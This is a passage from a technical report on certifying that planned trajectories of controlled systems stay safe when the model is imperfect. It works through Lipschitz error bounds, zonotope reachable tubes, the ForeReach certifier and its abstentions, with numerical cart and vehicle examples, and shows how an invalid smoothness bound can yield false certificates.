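Few users have any basis for choosing Γ. Maddalena and colleagues assume that a value is available and treat how to obtain one as outside the scope of their paper. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) call this assumption a central obstacle to using such methods in practice. They study tuning a controller by trial on the actual machine, where the software must avoid every setting that might be unsafe.

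Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) separate two parts of the assumption in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter account for control engineers. They consider it mostly harmless to assume that the unknown function lies in the kernel space, but problematic to assume a numerical bound on the function's norm, because they know of no way to derive such a bound from what engineers usually know about a machine. In their numerical experiments, an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations.

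Their alternative keeps the kernel model for deciding which setting to try next, but checks safety with only a Lipschitz bound and a noise bound. A poor kernel model can then slow the search without making it unsafe. This method also performed better than the existing ones on several classes of test function.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) answers the objection by estimating the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proving safety for the algorithm that uses the estimate. It notes that there were few earlier attempts. One of them extrapolated the norm from evenly spaced, noise-free samples, without a statistical guarantee. But even exact data cannot give an upper bound on the norm by themselves, so any such estimate needs a further assumption or a failure probability. A deterministic certifier cannot accept a failure probability, so it still needs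 a further assumption.

Part of the same criticism applies to a Lipschitz bound. Someone has to supply it too, and Fiedler and colleagues say practitioners must judge it case by case. But it is easier to judge, because an engineer can ask how many millimetres the cart's error could change over a metre of track and look for a physical reason. The norm has no such direct meaning, and it changes with the choice of kernel.

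### Six families of assumptions compared

In their supplement, Huang and colleagues compare six families of assumptions. They check whether the one-step measurements alone could contradict each assumption, and whether the assumption, if true, bounds the error at points away from the data, so that a tube can contain every possible trajectory of a given plan.

| Assumption | Can the data refute it? | Is it enough if true? |
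|---|---|---|
| New queries follow the same distribution as the calibration data | No | No |
| An error range fitted to the data also holds in use | No | No |
| Every query has enough measured neighbours, or a fitted smoothness scale is valid | No | No |
| The model error is affine | Yes | Yes, if the measurements vary in every direction |
| A set that contains all the measured errors is sufficient | No | No |
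| A declared Lipschitz bound holds for each pair of coordinates | Yes | Yes |

The assumption about distributions fails the second test because it gives coverage on average over random queries, whereas a certifier must assess one selected plan. The assumption about neighbours fails the first test because there are no neighbours where nobody has measured. The readings refute an affine error when no affine function passes within the noise bound of all of them. They refute a Lipschitz bound when two readings differ by more than the Lipschitz bound allows for the distance between them, plus twice the noise bound.

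Only the affine and Lipschitz assumptions pass both tests. The Lipschitz assumption is the weaker of the two, which is a good reason to prefer it. Any affine error Mz + b satisfies a Lipschitz bound whose constants are the absolute values of the entries of M, and many curved errors satisfy a Lipschitz bound too.

This comparison is not a reason to prefer it to everything else. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to the six families, the version of each and the two questions they chose. Their table leaves out size caps and kernel-norm bounds, both of which would pass. A reading of 0.4 on the cart would refute a cap of 0.25, and that cap was enough to certify the plan in the previous section. Data can also refute a norm bound that is too small, and a true one gives a finite envelope. Neither question covers whether anyone can justify the number chosen, which is the main objection to norm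 bounds.

### Contact and other jumps

All the smoothness restrictions fail if the model error jumps. A hand that touches a table, a joint that reaches its stop and a gearbox that changes gear can all produce very different next states from almost identical starting states. No finite L holds across such a jump. A Hölder condition fails too, because it also requires continuity.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, makes the difference between smooth and discontinuous errors precise. Take two models of a system that both have the Lipschitz bound L, and suppose their predictions differ by η at some point. For any smaller tolerance ε, they must then differ by more than ε at every point within a distance of

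(η − ε) / (2L).

Each model changes by at most L per unit of distance, so their difference changes by at most 2L per unit of distance. The difference can therefore fall from η to ε only over a distance of at least (η − ε)/(2L).

Aguilar Martín measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the region is a cube with volume ((η − ε)/L)ⁿ, where n is the number of state and input coordinates. For η = 1, ε = 0.1, L = 1 and n = 3, the two models must disagree over a volume of at least 0.729. With L = 10 the minimum is a thousand times smaller, so a smooth error can be confined to a small region only if it is steep. At the corner of a box-shaped domain, only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the cube lies inside the box, but the volume of that part is still positive.

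The same reasoning rules out the dangerous bump in this report's cart example. With L = 0.1, an error of 0.7 at x = 3.2 would require an error of at least 0.58 at x = 2, but the measurement there limits it to 0.15.

A discontinuous error can occupy an arbitrarily small volume. Aguilar Martín's main example is a cart with a position and a speed, and a wall that sets the speed to zero on contact. The flawed model, a computer program, leaves out the wall and is exact everywhere else. With the wall at position 8, only about 1.1 per cent of random test runs touched it, so a set of 40 runs has a 63 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the flawed model passes the test perfectly. A planner that relied on this model drove the cart into the wall in all 20 trials and earned an average reward of 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with the correct model.

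Some abrupt changes are kinks, where the slope changes suddenly but the value does not jump, as when a motor reaches its maximum torque. Aguilar Martín notes that such a boundary still has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the minimum volume applies to it.

A certifier can handle jumps in several ways, each with drawbacks. One is to restrict the *certification domain*, the region where the declared bound is claimed to hold, and abstain whenever a tube leaves it. Huang and colleagues do this, but their domain has to be convex, so they cannot cut a hole in it around an obstacle. Both of their test systems have smooth model errors, so their experiments do not show how the method handles contact.

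A size cap remains valid across a jump, and so does a Lipschitz bound with an added allowance for the jump's height. If the cart's track might contain a single step of up to 0.1 at an unknown place, then at 2.1 the interval from the measurement at 2 would widen from ±0.06 to ±0.16 around 0.1. Closer measurements at other positions could no longer narrow the interval from any single measurement below ±0.15 unless they also showed where the step is.

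Adding the contact to the simulator helps only if it is in exactly the right place. If the simulated wall is a centimetre from the real one, some motions end with the cart stopped in the simulator but not in reality, or the reverse. The model error for those motions is the cart's whole speed. Moving the simulated wall closer to the real one makes such motions rarer but does not shrink the jump in the model error.

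## Computing a sound tube for a fixed plan

Given a declared Lipschitz bound, a certifier can build a tube by calculation alone. It finds the model errors that the measurements and the bound allow at the first step of the plan and adds them to the nominal model's prediction. It then repeats the calculation from the resulting set. Suppose the engineer now declares L = 0.2 for the cart, twice the value used in the earlier comparison of assumptions.

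### The envelope at one point

As explained earlier, each measurement allows an interval of model errors that widens with distance, and the envelope is the overlap of these intervals. With readings r̃ᵢ taken at the points zᵢ and a noise bound σ, the envelope at z runs from

lower(z) = maxᵢ ( r̃ᵢ − σ − L·|z − zᵢ| ) to upper(z) = minᵢ ( r̃ᵢ + σ + L·|z − zᵢ| ).

At x = 0.5 on the cart's track, the measurement at 0 allows errors from −0.15 to 0.15, and the measurement at 1 allows errors from −0.05 to 0.25. Their overlap, from −0.05 to 0.15, is narrower than either interval. The measurement at 2 is too far away to narrow it further.

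In *Extension of range of functions*, McShane (1934) used a formula of this kind to extend a function from part of a space to the whole space without making it steeper. In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) combined the formula with bounded measurement noise and tested it on a water heater and a car with controlled suspension, among other systems. They also suggested first fitting an approximate model, by any method, and then applying the envelope to the difference between that model and the real system. Huang and colleagues do this with a simulator as the approximate model.

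No sound method with the same information can give a narrower interval at a single point, because the curve upper(z) is a possible model error. It is the minimum of several functions that each change by at most L per unit of distance, so it obeys the same limit. It also passes within the noise bound of every reading, unless the readings contradict the declared bound. The curve lower(z) is also a possible error, for similar reasons. A narrower interval would therefore exclude a possible error, and a tube built from that interval could miss the true trajectory.

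Milanese and Novara prove this for differentiable functions with a bounded gradient. Their two curves have corners, where they are not differentiable, but differentiable functions can come arbitrarily close to them. The midpoint of the envelope is the best single estimate of the error because it has the smallest worst-case deviation from the true error, half the envelope's width.

The envelope is optimal only when no other information is available. In *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, Calliess (2018) includes known upper and lower limits on the function in the formula, which can narrow the envelope further. Calliess also notes that the calculation needs only basic arithmetic and could run on a simple embedded microcontroller.

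### Four pushes with L = 0.2

The cart's first push begins at exactly 0, where the measurement limits the error to between −0.05 and 0.05, so the cart ends up between 0.95 and 1.05. Each later push begins at an unknown point in a known interval, so the certifier needs an envelope that holds at every point of that interval. It computes this envelope using, for each measurement, the largest distance to any point of the interval.

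The second push begins at most 0.05 from the measurement at 1, so the error lies within 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.06 of the reading of 0.1. The smallest start, plus the push and the smallest error, gives 0.95 + 1 + 0.04 = 1.99. The largest values give 1.05 + 1 + 0.16 = 2.21. The other pushes work in the same way:

| Push | Begins between | Largest distance to the nearest measurement | Model error between | Cart then lies between | Half-width |
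|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 1.99 and 2.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.99 and 2.21 | 0.21 | 0.008 and 0.192 | 2.998 and 3.402 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 2.998 and 3.402 | 1.402 | −0.230 and 0.430 | 3.768 and 4.832 | 0.532 |

The last interval ends 0.068 short of the wall at 4.9, and the earlier ones end well before it, so the certifier can certify the plan.

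The first three pushes begin close to measurements and add 0.05, 0.06 and 0.092 to the half-width. The fourth begins up to 1.402 from the nearest measurement and adds 0.33, of which 0.05 comes from noise and 0.28 from distance. Without the wall, a fifth push would more than double the half-width to 1.15, because its starting interval would be wider and even farther from the data.

The size cap of 0.25 gave a wider final interval, from 3.2 to 4.8, but it stays slightly farther from the wall. Using both limits cuts the fourth push's largest error from 0.43 to 0.25, and the final interval then ends at 4.652.

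No sound certifier that uses only the Lipschitz bound can move the upper end of the tube farther from the wall. If the track's error follows the curve upper(x), the cart stops at 1.05, 2.21, 3.402 and finally 4.832, which are exactly the upper ends in the table.

The lower ends are looser than necessary. If the error follows lower(x), the cart finishes at 3.880, but the table gives a lower end of 3.768. The calculation combines the lowest start of the fourth push, 2.998, with the lowest error in the envelope, −0.230, but an error that low is possible only at the interval's upper end, 3.402. The certifier treats the start and the error as independent, which keeps the tube sound but makes it wider.

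Using the largest distance can also widen the envelope itself when an interval lies between two measurements. For a push that begins between 1.4 and 1.6, using the largest distance gives an upper limit of 0.27, although no point in that interval allows an error above 0.25.

### Sets with several coordinates

The cart has one coordinate and a nominal model that adds the push. A vehicle has several coordinates that affect each other, and its nominal model is nonlinear. Its certifier needs a shape that can represent the links between coordinates and a way to pass that shape through a nonlinear function.

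The simplest shape is a box, with a separate interval for each coordinate, but boxes can grow even when the true set does not. If a square with half-side 1 turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has half-side 1.41. Turning that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a half-side of 2, even though the original square has now made a quarter turn and fits its old outline exactly. After eight such turns, the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

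Huang and colleagues therefore use *zonotopes*. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₖ called generators, and it contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ with each β between −1 and 1.

In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two usually give a parallelogram, and three can give a hexagon. To turn or stretch a zonotope, the computer applies the same operation to the centre and each generator, so the square in the example would not grow. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. According to *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the computation needed for an addition grows in proportion to the number of coordinates for zonotopes with as many generators as coordinates, but exponentially for general shapes with flat faces.

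A curved nominal model does not turn a zonotope into another zonotope. The certifier replaces the model with its tangent at the centre of the set and adds a bound on the difference. If w lists the half-widths of the smallest box around the set, and B_k,ij is the largest size on that box of the second derivative of output k with respect to coordinates i and j, the difference in output k is at most

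q_k = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ · B_k,ij · wⱼ.

For one coordinate with a half-width of 0.5 and a second derivative of at most 0.4, this is 0.05. Halving the half-width cuts it to a quarter, so linearisation adds little error when the tube is narrow. If the model is a straight-line function, q is zero and the image is exact.

The next set is the sum of three parts: the image of the current set under the tangent, a small box for the remainder q, and a box for the model error. The last box comes from the envelope, which the certifier calculates separately for each output using the earlier table of Lipschitz constants. This calculation requires the largest weighted distance from the zonotope to each measurement. Huang and colleagues derive an exact formula for it that compares every combination of signs, one sign per coordinate. Eight coordinates give 256 combinations, but only coordinates with a non-zero constant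 matter. The vehicle has two, so four combinations remain.

For a state of six numbers, the two boxes can add as many as twelve generators at each step. The vehicle's set starts as a box with six generators and could have 150 after 12 steps. *Order reduction* keeps the list short. Huang and colleagues allow five generators per state coordinate, or 30 for the vehicle. Their program keeps the generators that rank highest on a standard score and encloses the rest in a box. For instance, it would replace the diamond spanned by the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) with a square of half-side 0.2. The new set is larger but contains the old one, so the tube remains sound.

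### ForeReach, step by step

Huang and colleagues call their certifier ForeReach. Besides the usual inputs of a certifier, it needs the table of Lipschitz constants and the certification domain. It proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the nominal model's predictions from the measured next states to obtain the readings of the model error.
2. Compare every pair of readings. If two of them differ by more than the declared bound allows for their distance, plus twice the noise bound, abstain.
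3. Combine the current set of states with the next planned input, and draw the smallest box around the result. If any part of the box lies outside the certification domain, abstain.
4. Bound the remainder of the nominal model on that box. If there is no finite bound, abstain.
5. Calculate the envelope, form the next set and reduce its order. Repeat from step 3 until the plan ends.
6. Check each set against the unsafe region. If any set fails the check, abstain. Otherwise, return the tube with a certificate.

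ForeReach reports one of three causes when it abstains, and each suggests a different response. A *pairwise* abstention means the readings contradict the declared bound or the noise bound. If the cart's reading at 2 had been 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would have differed from the reading at 1 by 0.4, but L = 0.2 and the noise bound allow a difference of at most 0.3.

A *domain* abstention means that the tube may leave the region that the declared bound covers. If the engineer had declared L = 0.2 only for positions from 0 to 3, ForeReach would stop before the fourth push, because that push could begin at 3.402. ForeReach also reports a domain abstention when the nominal model's remainder has no finite bound.

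A *safety* abstention means the tube is complete but comes too close to the unsafe region. The cart would get one if the wall were at 4.8.

One way to check safety is to confirm that the set's half-width is smaller than the distance from its centre to the unsafe region, which means the set cannot touch that region. For the cart's last interval, the half-width is 0.532 and the centre, 4.3, is 0.6 from the wall, so the set does not reach the wall. This check is needlessly strict for a long, thin set that lies alongside an obstacle, because it treats the set as equally wide in all directions. Huang and colleagues' simulated obstacles are circles on the ground, so they instead calculate the distance from the set's outline to the centre of each circle and check that it exceeds the radius.

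The check covers only the positions at the time steps. The simulated vehicle's certification domain includes speeds up to 25 metres per second, and its time step is 0.1 seconds, so the vehicle can travel 2.5 metres between two checks. A user who needs clearance throughout the motion has to allow for this, for example by enlarging the obstacles.

### The containment proof

Huang and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that a complete ForeReach tube contains the trajectory for every starting state in the given set and every model error that satisfies the declared bound and fits the data within the noise bound. The proof goes one step at a time.

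The starting state lies in the first set by assumption. Suppose the state at time t lies in the set for time t. Then the state and the planned input together lie inside the box that the certifier checked, so the declared bound applies. The nominal model's prediction lies in the tangent image plus the remainder box, and the model error lies in the envelope. The true next state is the prediction plus the model error, so it lies in the sum of these sets. Order reduction can only enlarge this sum, so the true next state also lies in the next set of the tube. By induction, the tube contains the true state at every step of the plan.

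The proof holds for every allowed model error, so the tube is sound in the sense defined at the start. This proof assumes that the declared bound is correct over the whole domain, which data from scattered points cannot confirm.

It also depends on knowing exactly where each measurement began. Suppose the cart's recorded starting positions could be off by up to 0.02. A wrong starting position shifts the nominal prediction by up to 0.02, and the model error may differ by up to 0.2 · 0.02 = 0.004 between the recorded and the true position. The engineer would have to raise the noise bound from 0.05 to 0.074 to keep the tube sound. The final interval would then reach past 4.9, so the plan would lose its certificate.

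### The exact worst case

ForeReach allows the model error to take any value in the envelope at each step, independently of the other steps, so it includes sequences of errors that the real system cannot produce. For example, if a plan pushes the cart forward from x = 2, pulls it back to the same spot and pushes it forward again, the real error is the same for both pushes, but ForeReach allows it to differ.

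Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) include this link between steps in *Min Max Generalization for Two-Stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn to choose actions with a high total reward. Their data are much like the cart's, but without noise. Each data point is an isolated transition, with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Both the system and the reward are unknown, except for a Lipschitz bound on each. For a given sequence of actions, they try to find the lowest total reward that any system compatible with the data and these bounds could produce. They then look for the sequence whose lowest total is highest. A certifier needs only the first calculation, because someone has already chosen the plan.

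The search only has to find the most pessimistic trajectory, rather than go through the infinitely many compatible systems. A trajectory consists of one state and one reward per step. Each step must be compatible with all recorded transitions for the same action, and any two steps that use the same action must be compatible with each other.

The first step is easy because the starting state is known. Each recorded transition sets a lower limit on the reward, and the highest of these limits is the lowest possible reward, which is the lower end of the envelope without noise. The second step is much harder because its state is uncertain. The program has to search a region bounded by many spheres for the point with the lowest guaranteed reward, and the guaranteed reward can have many local minima.

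Fonteneau and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two steps. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the amount of data, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Fonteneau and colleagues therefore propose two approximations that never overestimate the lowest total reward. Both are at least as tight as an earlier bound that becomes very cautious where data are sparse, and both approach the true total as the data become denser.

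The hardness result concerns rewards and uses one ordinary distance for all coordinates, so it does not apply directly to ForeReach. Still, it makes it unsurprising that ForeReach computes an enclosing set rather than the exact one. The cart is an exception because it has one coordinate and L is below 1. A cart that starts a push farther along the track always ends it farther along, so following the two ends of the envelope gives the exact range of final positions.

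### Tests on a point mass and a vehicle

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on two simulated systems. The first is a point mass moving in a plane. Its target system has drag and a sideways force that the nominal model lacks. Both are weak at low speed and much stronger above a speed of about 0.9. The second is the vehicle with a state of six numbers. Its nominal model assumes that the tyres always grip, but in the target system the vehicle turns less sharply than the model predicts once its sideways acceleration exceeds about 0.9 times gravity.

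Each system had two kinds of test plan. *Supported* plans follow a corridor where measurements exist, and *unsupported* plans enter a region without them. For the vehicle, the supported plans are hard turns to one side, and the unsupported plans are hard turns to the other. The vehicle's model error is symmetrical, so data from one side would be enough for both if the certifier could use the symmetry, but a Lipschitz bound does not include it.

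| Result without measurement noise | Point mass, 100 measurements | Vehicle, 400 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported plans with a domain abstention | 79.5% | 94.7% |
| Unsupported plans with a safety abstention | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Completed tubes on unsupported plans that contained the trajectory | 100% | 100% |
| Safe supported plans that received a certificate | 99.8% | 98.3% |

Huang and colleagues call the figure in the last row certified recall. It is more informative than the containment figure, which follows from the theorem. They wrote the equations of both target systems, so they could check that the declared bounds were correct, and any missed trajectory in a noise-free test would have pointed to a programming error. No theorem guaranteed that the tubes would be narrow enough to certify nearly all the safe plans in the corridor.

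ForeReach certified none of the unsupported plans, including the safe ones. On the point mass, a less careful method certified all of these plans and was wrong on about half, so about half were safe. With correct declared bounds, the pairwise test caused no abstentions in the 140 settings where it ran.

The containment figure also covers only plans whose tubes were completed, and a domain abstention leaves a tube unfinished. With 250 unsupported plans in each of ten repetitions, the vehicle's 5.3 per cent corresponds to roughly 130 completed tubes out of 2,500. A certifier that always left its domain would have no containment figure, so the figure is best read alongside the abstention rate.

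### Which parts of the method matter

Replacing zonotopes with boxes made no difference for the point mass, probably because uncertainty in speed only adds to uncertainty in position, so a more flexible shape has nothing to cancel. For the vehicle, the zonotopes covered 24 to 58 per cent less area on the ground than the boxes. With 400 measurements, ForeReach certified 49.2 per cent of all supported plans with zonotopes and 41.5 per cent with boxes. Only about half of the supported plans were safe, so boxes would have certified roughly 83 per cent of the safe plans and zonotopes 98 per cent.

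The table of separate Lipschitz constants mattered far more. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a single constant, every plan left the certification domain and ForeReach issued no certificates. The vehicle's largest constant, about 0.61, describes how fast the heading error changes with the steering angle. If it also applied to position, a measurement taken ten metres away would allow a heading error of about six radians, almost a full turn, which the zeros in the table prevent. Most of the certificates therefore depend on knowledge of the vehicle's structure as well as a limit on steepness.

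A nominal model helps in a similar way, but Alanwar and colleagues calculate reachable sets without one. For a linear system, they find a set that contains every linear model compatible with the noisy data, then apply all the models in it to the current set of states at once. Suppose a system's next state is a times its current state, plus a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. If the system once moved from 2 to 1, a must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If its state is now between 3 and 4, its next state will therefore be between 1.25 and 2.3.

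With several coordinates, a is a matrix, and Alanwar and colleagues use a *matrix zonotope*, whose centre and generators are matrices. They can narrow it with partial knowledge, such as limits on some entries or knowing that certain states do not affect each other, but this takes more computation. Their Algorithm 6 extends the approach to nonlinear systems with a Lipschitz bound, and they prove that its sets contain the true reachable set.

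Algorithm 6 is the older method mentioned at the start. With 25, 100 and 400 measurements, it contained every unsupported trajectory of the vehicle but certified none of the safe plans in the corridor. Huang and colleagues do not isolate the reason. One likely cause is that a method without a nominal model needs a Lipschitz bound on the whole system, which they calculate is about 11 times as large for the vehicle as the bound on the model error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Algorithm 6, because its inventors designed it for engineers who have no simulator.

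### Bounded and unbounded noise

The containment theorem requires a hard limit on the measurement noise, but the main noisy tests of Huang and colleagues use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which is unbounded. If a reading falls outside the assumed noise bound, the proof no longer applies. If an engineer set the bound at three standard deviations, a single reading would stay within it 99.7 per cent of the time, but the chance that all 400 readings of one quantity would stay within it is only about 34 per cent.

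One bad reading produces a bad tube only if it sets one end of an envelope and the other assumptions leave too little room to absorb the mistake. In the main tests, the noise had a standard deviation of only 5 per cent of the median model error and contributed about 0.03 per cent of the envelope's width along the vehicle's corridor. ForeReach's completed tubes again contained every unsupported trajectory, but noise this small could hardly have changed the result.

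In a separate test, Huang and colleagues raised the noise until its standard deviation was 3.3 times the median model error. ForeReach then certified 86.7 per cent of safe supported plans, down from 98.3 per cent. The method therefore remained useful with much noisier measurements, but this noise was also unbounded, so the theorem does not guarantee the certificates ForeReach issued.

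## Where the smoothness constant comes from, and how it can be wrong

The containment proof holds only if the declared bound is true, and so far nobody has given a reason for declaring L = 0.2 on the cart's track. The best justification for such a number comes from known physics. A certified bound on a neural network covers only part of what the certifier needs, and an estimate from the measurements gives no guarantee.

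### Derivatives of known physics

If the model error has a differentiable formula, the largest size of its derivative on the certification domain is a valid Lipschitz bound. With several coordinates, each entry in the table of constants needs its own maximum:

L_kℓ ≥ the largest value of |∂r_k/∂z_ℓ| on the certification domain.

This works because the domain is convex. The straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and along that line the error cannot change faster than the derivatives allow.

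The formula usually contains numbers the engineer knows only roughly, such as a friction coefficient, so the maximum must be taken over their possible values too. Suppose the cart's error comes entirely from the tilt of the track and equals c times the tilt where the push begins. If c is at most 2, and the builder guarantees that the tilt changes by at most 0.1 per unit of track, the slope of the error is at most 2 · 0.1 = 0.2, which would justify the declared bound. If both limits are raised by 5 per cent, the product is 0.22 and the plan is still certified. If they are raised by 10 per cent, the product is 0.242 and the plan is no longer certified, because the tube reaches the wall once L exceeds about 0.239.

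Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their simulated vehicle with 400 noise-free measurements. They computed a bound that holds for every combination of design parameters within given ranges, and gave the certifier only the ends of the ranges.

| Range of each parameter | Size of the bound, relative to the bound for known parameters | Safe supported plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 1.18 | 99.3% |
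| ±10% | 1.61 | 97.5% |
| ±20% | 2.84 | 87.0% |

ForeReach issued no false certificates for the unsupported plans in any of these tests. The declared bound in the main experiment was about 1.5 times the bound for known parameters, which made it close to the bound for ±10%.

The test was favourable in one respect, because the formula was exactly right and only its parameters were uncertain. Parameter ranges do not cover effects that the formula leaves out. If part of the cart's rail is worn, the error there has little to do with tilt, and no range for c will account for it.

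### Searching for the steepest slope

The maximum of a complicated derivative is rarely obvious. The largest value found at many sample points may be too low, because the steepest point can lie between them. *Interval arithmetic* avoids this by calculating with whole ranges of numbers.

The derivative x(1 − x), for example, has a maximum of 0.25 for x between 0 and 1. Both factors are at most 1, so their product is at most 1. Splitting the range into equal pieces and bounding both factors on each piece lowers this limit to 0.5 with two pieces, 0.375 with four and 0.3125 with eight. All of these limits are valid, but the earlier ones are looser. Interval global optimisation, which Huang and colleagues list among the sources of certified bounds, saves work by splitting only the pieces that could still contain the maximum.

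For the vehicle, whose model error depends only on speed and steering angle, they used a fixed grid instead. They divided speeds up to 25 metres per second and steering angles up to 0.48 radians into 16,000 by 8,000 cells, and bounded the derivative in each cell by multiplying the largest values its factors could take there. The resulting bounds were 0.012 for speed and 0.408 for steering angle, and they declared larger values of 0.018 and 0.610.

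That grid has 128 million cells for two coordinates. An equally fine grid over all eight state and input coordinates would have more than 10³¹ cells, so this method depends on knowing which coordinates have no effect. It also requires a formula for the model error.

### Bounds on a neural network

When engineers have no formula, they often train a neural network to predict the next state or the model error. A trained network is itself a formula, so they can bound its slope without sampling. Finding its smallest valid Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with two layers, so practical methods calculate an upper bound.

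The simplest method finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, then multiplies these factors together. The resulting bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every distance unchanged. For ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds a million.

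LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) accounts for how the layers combine. It uses the fact that common activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers, have limited slopes. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope between any two inputs is between 0 and 1. LipSDP represents this limit as a quadratic inequality for each neuron. A solver then finds the smallest number t that satisfies a matrix inequality, and √t is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review).

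The original theorem also allowed inequalities that link two neurons, and these can be false. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −1 to 0. The difference between the inputs stays at 1, but the difference between the ReLU outputs rises from 0 to 1. The linked inequality rules this out. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the theorem with a diagonal matrix, which leaves out these links.

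LipSDP is also slow for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, despite recent progress, methods based on it can only handle much smaller networks than the simple product can. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the newer method ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, usually gives looser bounds, and some later variants often improve on it.

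All these methods bound the slope of the network, but a certifier needs to know how the network's error changes, and that also depends on the real machine. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, make this dependence explicit. They build networks that satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound γ by design, and assume that the real system has a Lipschitz bound K. The difference between the two then has a bound of at most K + γ. If the network misses a reading by e, its error at a distance d from that measurement is at most

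e + (K + γ) · d + c,

where c is the noise bound.

On a simulated robot arm with two links, their networks had a γ of 2.55, compared with an average of about 15 for ordinary networks. The calculated limit on the prediction error fell from over 4 to below 1. These figures are for exact readings and a known K. Even after certifying γ, the engineer still has to justify K.

A bound on the network's error could help instead. If a network with Lipschitz bound γ predicts the model error to within δ everywhere, the model error can change by at most γd + 2δ over a distance d. But the engineer then has to justify δ where nobody has measured the model error.

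### Estimates from the measurements

The most direct estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two measurements. Calliess attributes this estimate to Strongin and notes that, without noise, it never exceeds the smallest valid constant. It is therefore either right or too low, and if it is too low, the uncertainty bounds can be too narrow.

Noise can make the estimate much too high, because two readings taken close together may differ by up to twice the noise bound. Calliess therefore subtracts that amount:

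L̂ = the largest value of (|r̃ᵢ − r̃ⱼ| − 2σ) / |zᵢ − zⱼ| over all pairs, or 0 if that is negative.

In one of Calliess's examples, with a Hölder condition of α = ½ and noise of up to 0.5, the correction lowers the estimate from 128 to 2.4. The corrected estimate never exceeds the true constant either. Calliess proves that as the measurements become dense everywhere, predictions based on this estimate approach the true function, up to an error that depends on the noise. This guarantee is asymptotic, so a certifier with three measurements cannot use it.

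Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, start from the smallest constant for which at least one function fits the data, and recommend a value slightly above it. This smallest constant equals L̂.

For the cart, the steepest slope between two readings is 0.1. The corrected estimate is 0, because a constant error of 0.05 is within the noise bound of all three readings. A certifier that used L = 0 would predict positions of exactly 1.05, 2.1, 3.15 and 4.2. On the example track, the first push takes the cart to 1, so this tube is wrong from the first step. A value of L "slightly larger" than zero would hardly be better.

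### What the consistency test can detect

The pairwise test in ForeReach allows for twice the noise bound because each of the two readings can be off by σ. If the declared bound is true, they satisfy

|r̃ᵢ − r̃ⱼ| ≤ |r(zᵢ) − r(zⱼ)| + 2σ ≤ L · |zᵢ − zⱼ| + 2σ.

The envelope needs only a single σ because it compares one reading with the true error.

A declared bound passes the test exactly when it is at least L̂. For the cart, L̂ is zero, so the three readings cannot rule out any declared bound. No other test on the same readings could rule out more bounds, because if every pair passes, the upper limit of the envelope is a possible model error consistent with both the readings and the bound.

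Passing never establishes the bound, however many measurements there are. Huang and colleagues prove this with another bump. Choose a ball that contains no measurements and an error function r₀ that fits the data. Let ψ be a smooth function that is zero outside the ball but not everywhere inside it, and define

r_a = r₀ + a · ψ.

All these functions have the same values at the measured points, so they can produce the same readings and the same test result. Now take two points p and q in the ball at which ψ differs by some amount D above zero. Between them, r_a changes by at least

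a · D − |r₀(p) − r₀(q)|.

For a large enough a, this exceeds L · |p − q|, so r_a violates the declared bound even though the readings pass the test. The proof works for any finite L and any finite set of measurements.

### False certificates

Suppose the cart's rail is worn beyond x = 2.5. Up to that point the error is the same as on the example track, but from there it rises with a slope of 1:

r(x) = 0.1 + (x − 2.5) for x above 2.5.

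The readings at 0, 1 and 2 do not change, so the test passes and the certifier still certifies the plan at L = 0.2. The first three pushes take the cart to 1, 2.1 and 3.2. The error at 3.2 is 0.8, so the fourth push takes it to 5.0. That is 0.1 past the wall and outside the tube, which ends at 4.832.

A measurement at x = 3 would have revealed the problem. Without noise, it would be 0.6, which differs from the reading at x = 2 by 0.5, while L = 0.2 and the noise bound allow a difference of only 0.3. A measurement at x = 2.7 would have been too close to x = 2 to reveal it. Without noise, it would be 0.3, a difference of 0.2. The test allows 0.24, so the certifier would still issue the false certificate.

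Huang and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in simulation, using a model error that was flat at every measured point but rose steeply above a certain speed. Three estimators of the smoothness constant returned zero: Strongin's, Calliess's, and one modelled on the planner of Knuth and colleagues, which extrapolates from the largest sampled slopes.

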